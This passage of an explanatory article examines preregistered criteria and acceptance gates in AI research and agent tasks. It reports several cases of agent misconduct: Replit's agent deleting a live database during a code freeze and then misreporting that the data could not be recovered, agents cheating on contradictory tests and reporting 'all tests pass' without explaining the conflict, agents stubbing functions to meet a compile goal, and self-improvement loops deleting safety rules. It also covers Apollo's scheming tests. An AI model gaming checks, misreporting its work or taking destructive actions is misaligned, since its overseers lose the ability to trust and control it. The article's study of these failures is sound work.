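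The scoring of refusals had the largest effect. The registration specified an AI judge, but in an earlier version of the paper Gringras used a program that searched for telltale wording. Such a program can easily mistake a long, cautious answer for a refusal, or the reverse. On a scale where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect, the program and the judge agreed at only 0.35. When Gringras went back to the judge, four of his five exploratory findings changed:

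| Exploratory finding | Keyword program | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Collapse in a measure of agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's "boundary softening" | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Information leaking between calls | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Types of safety behaviour | Three distinct types | Distinct only in clear-cut cases |

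Gringras's change of scorer is easy to defend, even though it came after the results were in, because it restored the method he had registered. Without the registration, he could have kept whichever scorer produced the more compelling results, and readers would have had no particular reason to object. But he still published a version with the wrong scorer, so somebody had to compare the paper with the plan, as with medical trials.

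The registered judge could be wrong, but a second judge, Opus 4.6, agreed with it on about 95% of the answers that Gringras could compare. Opus 4.6 was also one of the models under test, and Gringras had built most of his software with its help. Without its results, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. He would like someone to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

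### A rule that the code didn't apply

A researcher can also set a rule before the results arrive and then run code that applies a different one. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) studies agents that can edit their own instructions and keep memories. In an April pilot, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered ten workplace security questions under several conditions. Tallam changed the models' self-description to make them more direct, added a set of memories, and then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

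The pilot measured the fraction of the change in answers that remained after the description was restored. For example, if the answers were 0.20 away from the originals after the edit and memories, and still 0.15 away after the description was restored, the fraction would be 0.75. A fraction of zero would mean that restoring the description had undone the whole change.

Tallam would go ahead with a larger study if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was above 0.30 on at least one of two measures, in both models. The timeline was:

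- 16 April, 16:48: Tallam saves the rule in the project's version history.
- 18 April, 14:25:54: Tallam saves the verdict, which is to go ahead.
- 18 April, 14:26:36: Tallam corrects the code that produced the verdict, 42 seconds later.

The code had required only one model to pass on one measure. If GPT-4o-mini had passed and Claude Haiku had failed, the code would have approved a study that the written rule blocked. But both models passed on both measures, with lower ends between 0.72 and 0.94, so the code and the written rule led to the same result. The correction also made the code stricter, which is less suspicious than loosening it.

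Tallam discloses all this, but outsiders couldn't check it at the time because the project was private. The saved times also don't show when Tallam first saw the results. The name of the results file includes a time about 13 minutes before the verdict.

The pass turned out to mean little. In GPT-4o-mini, restoring the description left the answers about as far in meaning from the originals (0.149) as editing it with no memories present had (0.153). Tallam acknowledges that almost any change to what a model reads might have this effect, and that the pilot had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memories. With that design, a threshold of 0.30 was easy to pass whether or not memory was the cause.

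### What counts as proof that the rule came first

Several kinds of record can help to show that a rule came before a result:

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | This file is identical to the one that produced the hash | When the file was written |
| Private commit | The order of events in the author's own history | Whether the author altered the dates or the history |
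| Public commit | Outsiders could read the rule once it was public | Whether the author had already run the test in private |
| Timestamp service | The hash existed by a certain time | Whether the author also stamped other versions |
| Outside registry | A neutral body held this plan on this date | Earlier runs, and whether the author followed the plan |
| Run log that names the code version | Which version of the code and rules a run used | Other runs that the author never published |

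A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. An author can therefore publish the hash today and the file next month, and anyone can confirm that the two match. This is useful when the plan has to stay secret for a while, but someone could publish the hashes of twenty different rules and later reveal only the rule that the results satisfied. A registry that eventually makes every entry public would expose this.

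A commit (a saved version in a project's history) takes its date from the author's own computer, and the author can set that clock to any time. Tallam therefore calls the pilot's preregistration "self-asserted". Tallam later deposited the files in a public archive, which records what they contained on the day of the deposit but can't prove that the rule existed on 16 April. For the larger study, Tallam planned to send a hash of the plan to a public timestamp service before the first run.

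In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) used public commits to record the plan for a study of trading agents. Qian amended the plan three times, publishing each amendment before the runs it applied to. One amendment was needed because the model's provider rejected a setting the plan required. Readers can see what changed and when, which is much better than having only the final plan.

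*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) uses run logs as evidence that the rules were fixed before the results arrived. Each log records the version of the code that produced it and whether the code had unsaved changes. For one series of games, Bronder committed the rules 18 seconds before the run started, and the log lists that version with no unsaved changes. He would have had to fabricate hours of logs to fake this order. The evidence is weaker in other cases, which he discloses. He drafted the rules for his first series while it was already running, though before reading any results, and another log shows unsaved changes.

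None of these records proves that the author hadn't already run the experiment. This is the largest weakness for tests that are easy to run, and using an outside registry doesn't fix it.

### Reporting a test that nothing passed

A fixed rule is most useful when it leads to a disappointing result and the researchers publish that result anyway. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, looked for a way to make reasoning models cheaper to run. These models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a developer could interrupt one repeatedly, ask for its current answer each time, and stop it once the answers agree.

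The team listed 3,520 versions of this stopping rule and set three gates. To pass the strictest, a version could lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy and had to save at least 10% of the tokens. The other gates allowed losses of 2 and 3.5 points but required savings of 20% and 30%. The savings also had to appear in most of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. The team promised not to loosen the gates and, if no version passed a gate, to report that as the finding.

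No rule passed any gate on the problems set aside for the decision. On the training problems, 478 rules had passed at least one gate, so a team that looked only at those problems could have reported success. Among rules that stayed within the 1-point limit, the best saved 0.2% of the tokens.

The result also depended on the averaging method. The plan gave each of the 18 combinations equal weight, although some contained only six or eight problems. If every problem counts equally, the best rule within the 1-point limit saves 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. A team free to choose the averaging method and adjust the limit slightly after seeing the results could have reported a near success instead of a clear failure.

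DEER, an existing method that stops when the model is confident at a natural break in its reasoning, passed all three gates. At the setting chosen for the strictest gate, it lost 0.33 points and saved 28% of the tokens.

Mo and colleagues kept their plan and its hash in their own repository, not with an outside registry. In their appendix headed "Preregistration Text", they report that the strictest gate was empty for DEER as well, which contradicts the rest of the paper. A plan written before the results can't include them, so this text can't be the unaltered original. If a registry held a copy, readers could check the original.

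Qian reports a different kind of failure, in which the experiment did not meet the requirements for its test. One part of the study was meant to test a formula for how groups of agents respond to rewards and controls, which applies only if the agents keep pursuing varied goals. Qian had therefore required a spread of at least 5.31 in at least six of nine conditions. No condition qualified, because the agents converged in all 72 runs and the spread never rose above 4.85. The preset verdict for this outcome was "cannot answer", so Qian describes the formula as "retired, not falsified". Without that third option, the result would have had to count as evidence for or against a formula the study had not tested.

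### Early criteria that measure the wrong thing

Mo and colleagues also found that the stopping rules failed because agreement showed only that the answer hadn't changed yet, not that the model had finished. Under one typical rule, 216 stops landed on an answer that the model would later have abandoned, and in 155 of those cases it would have replaced a wrong answer with the right one. Setting the limit more carefully would not have fixed this problem.

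The measure can also depend on details that nobody thinks of as part of the criterion, such as which answers a model can choose from. In Bronder's games, a model explores a world and must declare whether it has completed its quest. When the only options were "complete" and "unreachable", it made one of those claims in 38 of 40 games. When "incomplete" was added as a third option in the same games, it made one of the original two claims in 7 of 40. In the second version, the software was also set to record the weaker claim when in doubt, so the extra option may not explain the whole difference. Still, the same model would have failed a limit on overconfident claims in the first version and passed it in the second.

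The problem is harder for early warnings about dangerous behaviour, because the behaviour may not exist yet. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. In 2024 it built early-warning tests of abilities it thought a scheming model would need, such as reasoning about itself and about what others know. Later that year it published tests of scheming itself. In a 2025 research note, it compared the two sets and found that the early tests were poor predictors of the later ones.

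Suppose a developer promised to add safeguards once a model passed such an early test. If only half of the models that go on to scheme pass the test, the promise would not trigger safeguards for the other half, even if the developer registered it years ahead and kept it exactly. Apollo could discover the weakness only because it later measured scheming more directly. A developer that relies on an early-warning test would do well to schedule the same comparison when it sets the threshold, and to say how poor a match would lead it to replace the test.

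## Task scope and success criteria for AI agents

An early-warning test can be a poor measure even if nobody is trying to beat it. The problem is worse when people give a job to an AI agent, because the agent works directly towards their criterion and often has enough access to change it. The people assigning the job set a task scope, which limits what the agent may touch, and often an acceptance gate, a fixed check that its work must pass to be accepted.

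### The Bun port

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand and small slips cause leaks and crashes. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he writes that the job took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at public prices, and that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Anthropic, which makes the model he used, has owned Bun since December 2025, so he was assessing his employer's product.)

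The new code had to pass tests that Bun's developers had written before the project began. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first full run on the project's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he checked by hand that the tests were running.

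Sumner had more trouble with a looser intermediate goal. When he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they met the goal by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The test suite would probably have exposed most of the stand-ins anyway, since an empty function rarely returns the right result.

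The tests still missed at least 19 faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which nobody had much reason to test for while Bun was written in only one. In one case, the Rust compiler removed a check from the release version, along with an action written inside that check, so a feature worked in the developers' version but broke in the public one. In another, a placeholder of 64 replaced a value of 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

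One test also failed because of an improvement. It required an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully. Somebody then has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong. Sumner's count of skipped and deleted tests doesn't include tests whose expected result changed.

The gate did not cover other questions, such as whether the team could maintain the new code and whether it was secure. Sumner read much of the new code side by side with the original. He also merged the new version before releasing it, because he was confident enough to commit to it but not yet to ship it to everyone. After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and ran continuous tests with random input, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June.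 Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the program.

Two AI reviewers, instructed to look for faults, had also examined each change. AI review alone would have been a much weaker check. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of wrong code and rejected 8% of correct code. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong code but rejected 58% of the correct code, so it did barely better than rejecting about 58% of all the code at random. Sumner's reviewers had the easier task of checking whether a translation matched its original, and the test suite could catch some of what they missed.

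### A written freeze and an open database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it himself.

In its apology, the agent described itself as panicking. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, and the setup of Lemkin's project explains the damage better. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the agent had direct access to the production database, which held real business data, while developing the app. The company hadn't realised that the preview and development versions shared a single database. It had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but nothing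 in the system enforced the warnings.

An enforced permission limits what an agent can do even when the agent ignores a written instruction. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignoring a "do not delete" instruction on each action. Over 1,000 actions, it has about a 63% chance of violating the instruction at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If the agent's account has no right to delete anything, the same attempts only produce error messages.

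Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now read production data through a copy but can't change it. An agent's mistake could still destroy real data, but only after a person publishes the app. Replit then applies any changes to the development database's structure, including deleted tables and columns, to the production database.

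Sumner used both instructions and enforced limits. Early in the Bun port, the agents ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, and telling them never to use those commands seems to have solved the problem. For tests that could exhaust the machine's resources, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. An enforced limit protects only the resource it covers, and it can have flaws, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed.

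Enforcement also makes agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 89 tasks with and without typical company restrictions. The operating system enforced the restrictions, and the agents were not told about them. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points and costs rose by 16% to 167%. The agents tended to use up their time or submit wrong solutions rather than stop early. Seven of the tasks were impossible under that policy, which accounts for part of the loss, and with three attempts per task, the differences between agents are only rough estimates. Still, a company that tightens permissions should expect lower success rates and higher costs, and should expect to change tasks that the permissions make impossible.

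### Tests that an honest agent must fail

Sumner's agents could pass his tests by doing the job properly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what agents do when that is impossible. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. A program that follows the specification must fail, so they count every pass as cheating. Their standard instructions told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

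On 349 tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the type of task.

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

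Write-protecting the tests stops agents from cheating by editing them, but not by other methods. It was particularly effective with Opus 4.1, because the Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 often used other methods. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks, which did not happen with write-protection.

Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person also reduced cheating in some models. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

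In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on the same principle with newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification, and ran each model 120 times. The table includes Gemini and Kimi, which they added after the registered experiment.

| Model | Cheated | Edited the tests | Clearly explained the conflict when cheating |
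|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 0 | 19 of 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 18 | 30 of 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 9 | 23 of 78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 0 | 70 of 83 |

The agents edited the tests in only 27 of the 467 cheating runs, so write-protection would have made little difference here.

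"Cheating" is a slightly harsh word for some of this behavior, because the agent's instructions set conflicting criteria. They told it to follow the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, without saying which took priority. Ozer and Nti later added a short statement that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is an acceptable outcome. With that statement, no model cheated in any of the 280 runs. Two of the seven models had never cheated anyway, so only 200 of those runs are informative, and zero cases in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. This follow-up was not preregistered and used small tasks, but the effect was large for such a small change to the instructions.

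Ambiguity in the task doesn't excuse the unclear reporting. In 97% of the cheating runs, the model's written reasoning noted the conflict, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. A user who read "all tests pass" would usually not have known that the program broke the specification.

*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) found similar behaviour when agents could see the score they were working towards. GPT models exploited the evaluation in 61% of runs and Claude models in 27%, most often by copying the answers used for scoring. Greater ability doesn't seem to prevent this. In *CheatBench* (2026), which plants clues that agents could use to cheat, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models and acted on fewer of those they found.

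### A minimum gain set in advance

Many research tasks give an agent a score to improve but no specification it could violate. An agent might run 87 experiments and report the program that scored best. Suppose all 87 programs are really no better than the baseline, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.015. The program with the best score will still appear, on average, about 0.037 better than the baseline.

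Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose the Discovery Certification Protocol for such claims. Before the run, the team registers the task, the baseline, the budget, the statistical analysis and the smallest gain that would be useful. The agent's final result is then fixed before anyone sees its score on sealed data, so the agent can't pick whichever program was luckiest on those data. The protocol's first gate requires

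LCB[μ(A) − μ(b)] ≥ δ,

where μ(A) and μ(b) are the average scores of the new result and the baseline, LCB is the lower confidence bound on the difference, and δ is the preset minimum.

For example, suppose the measured gain is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.015. The one-sided 95% lower bound is

0.04 − 1.645 × 0.015 ≈ 0.015.

The result fails if the team registered a minimum of 0.02, but a team that chose the minimum after seeing the result could pick 0.01 and pass. The same measured gain would pass at 0.02 with slightly over 50% more data, if the plan allowed for a larger test.

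The gate is stricter than an ordinary significance test, which would require only a lower bound above zero. But it doesn't show that 0.02 was a sensible minimum, and a team that sets the minimum too high will reject useful improvements. The protocol also relies on a trustworthy record that the registration came first, and hashes and registries have their usual limits in providing one.

Ning and colleagues' own audits hardly tested the first gate, because the gains were large and the team scored every item in each finite test set, so it could use exact averages without a confidence interval. In one audit, an agent cut the work a database had to do by 88.55%. The team ran the audits itself and issued no formal certificates because, under the protocol, only an independent authority can issue them.

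The second gate tests whether the agent's experiments were needed. Fresh agents try to match the original run's score, given the same starting information but none of the run's results. In two audits with real data, none of 96 attempts succeeded, which puts the chance of success per attempt below about 4.7% with 99% confidence.

### What a fixed gate can't see

Some agents improve themselves by editing their own instructions, keeping an edit only if it passes an acceptance gate. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) ran 411 of these improvement loops to find out what happens to overlapping safety rules.

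In one of So and colleagues' two simulated environments, an agent keeps login details for several users and must not use the wrong person's account. Its instructions contain four safeguards: every note names its owner, and the agent must check a stored login against the requester's details, check the account after logging in, and never act for someone else. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two is enough to prevent misuse. Deleting one of them therefore changes almost nothing that a gate can measure, although it may leave only one barrier. So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked".

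In most of the loops, the researchers proposed the deletions themselves to see which ones a gate would accept. The table gives the results for six loops per gate in the login environment. "Unprotected" means that at some point the instructions allowed misuse in more than 5% of tests. The last column shows how often a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused an account when given the final instructions.

| An edit passes if the agent | Loops that became unprotected | Misuse with the weaker model |
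|---|---|---|
| Solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| Solves more tasks, with no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 40% |
| Solves more tasks and passes 120 harm tests | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| Solves more tasks and stays safe with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| Solves significantly more tasks | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

Testing for harm kept the agent safe with its original model, but many spare safeguards still disappeared. The weaker model couldn't rely on the same safeguards as the original, so the loss mattered as soon as someone switched models.

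The significance test did best here because these safeguards barely hindered the agent, so deleting them brought no real gain. In the other environment, an agent that clears old files had only three steps per task, and its safeguards used some of them. Removing all four safeguards raised DeepSeek's success rate from 30% to 100%. Under the same significance test, 7 of 12 loops then became unprotected, because the deletions did improve the score and so passed the test.

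More data made this worse. The smallest gain that a significance test can reliably detect shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks. When one safeguard reduced success by 15 percentage points, all six loops stayed protected with gates that used 20 tasks, but none did with gates that used 40. A preset minimum gain like Ning and colleagues' would limit this effect because the gate would reject smaller gains regardless of the number of tasks. The gate would still approve deleting any safeguard whose removal raised success by at least the minimum.

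The study covers two environments with four safeguards each, mostly with planted deletions, so it doesn't show how often real systems lose safeguards this way. The worst misuse came from weak models that could solve only about 5% of the ordinary login tasks, and two stronger models showed little of it. So and colleagues registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held and 49 failed. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind their main claims came out as predicted, though three of the others pointed in the predicted direction. The basic mechanism doesn't depend on those details, because a gate that measures only current behaviour can't detect the loss of a spare safeguard.

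One remedy is to remove each safeguard in turn and check that the agent stays safe. In the file-clearing environment, this kept every loop protected but lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points compared with having no safeguards. Another remedy, which lowers the success rate less, is to prevent the agent from changing the safety text. Freezing only the most important rule, which required the agent to ask a file's owner before deleting the file, also kept every loop protected and lowered the success rate by 5 points.

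Even when a rule's wording is frozen, changes elsewhere in an agent's instructions can undermine it. So and colleagues let GEPA, an existing tool for improving instructions, rewrite the login agent's text in three runs. GEPA kept every credential rule word for word, but in two of the runs it rewrote the template for notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still caused no harm with these instructions, but the weaker model misused accounts in 2 of 40 tests with one set and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original text. Rerunning the misuse tests with the weaker model revealed the problem, which a comparison of the old and new safety rules would have missed.
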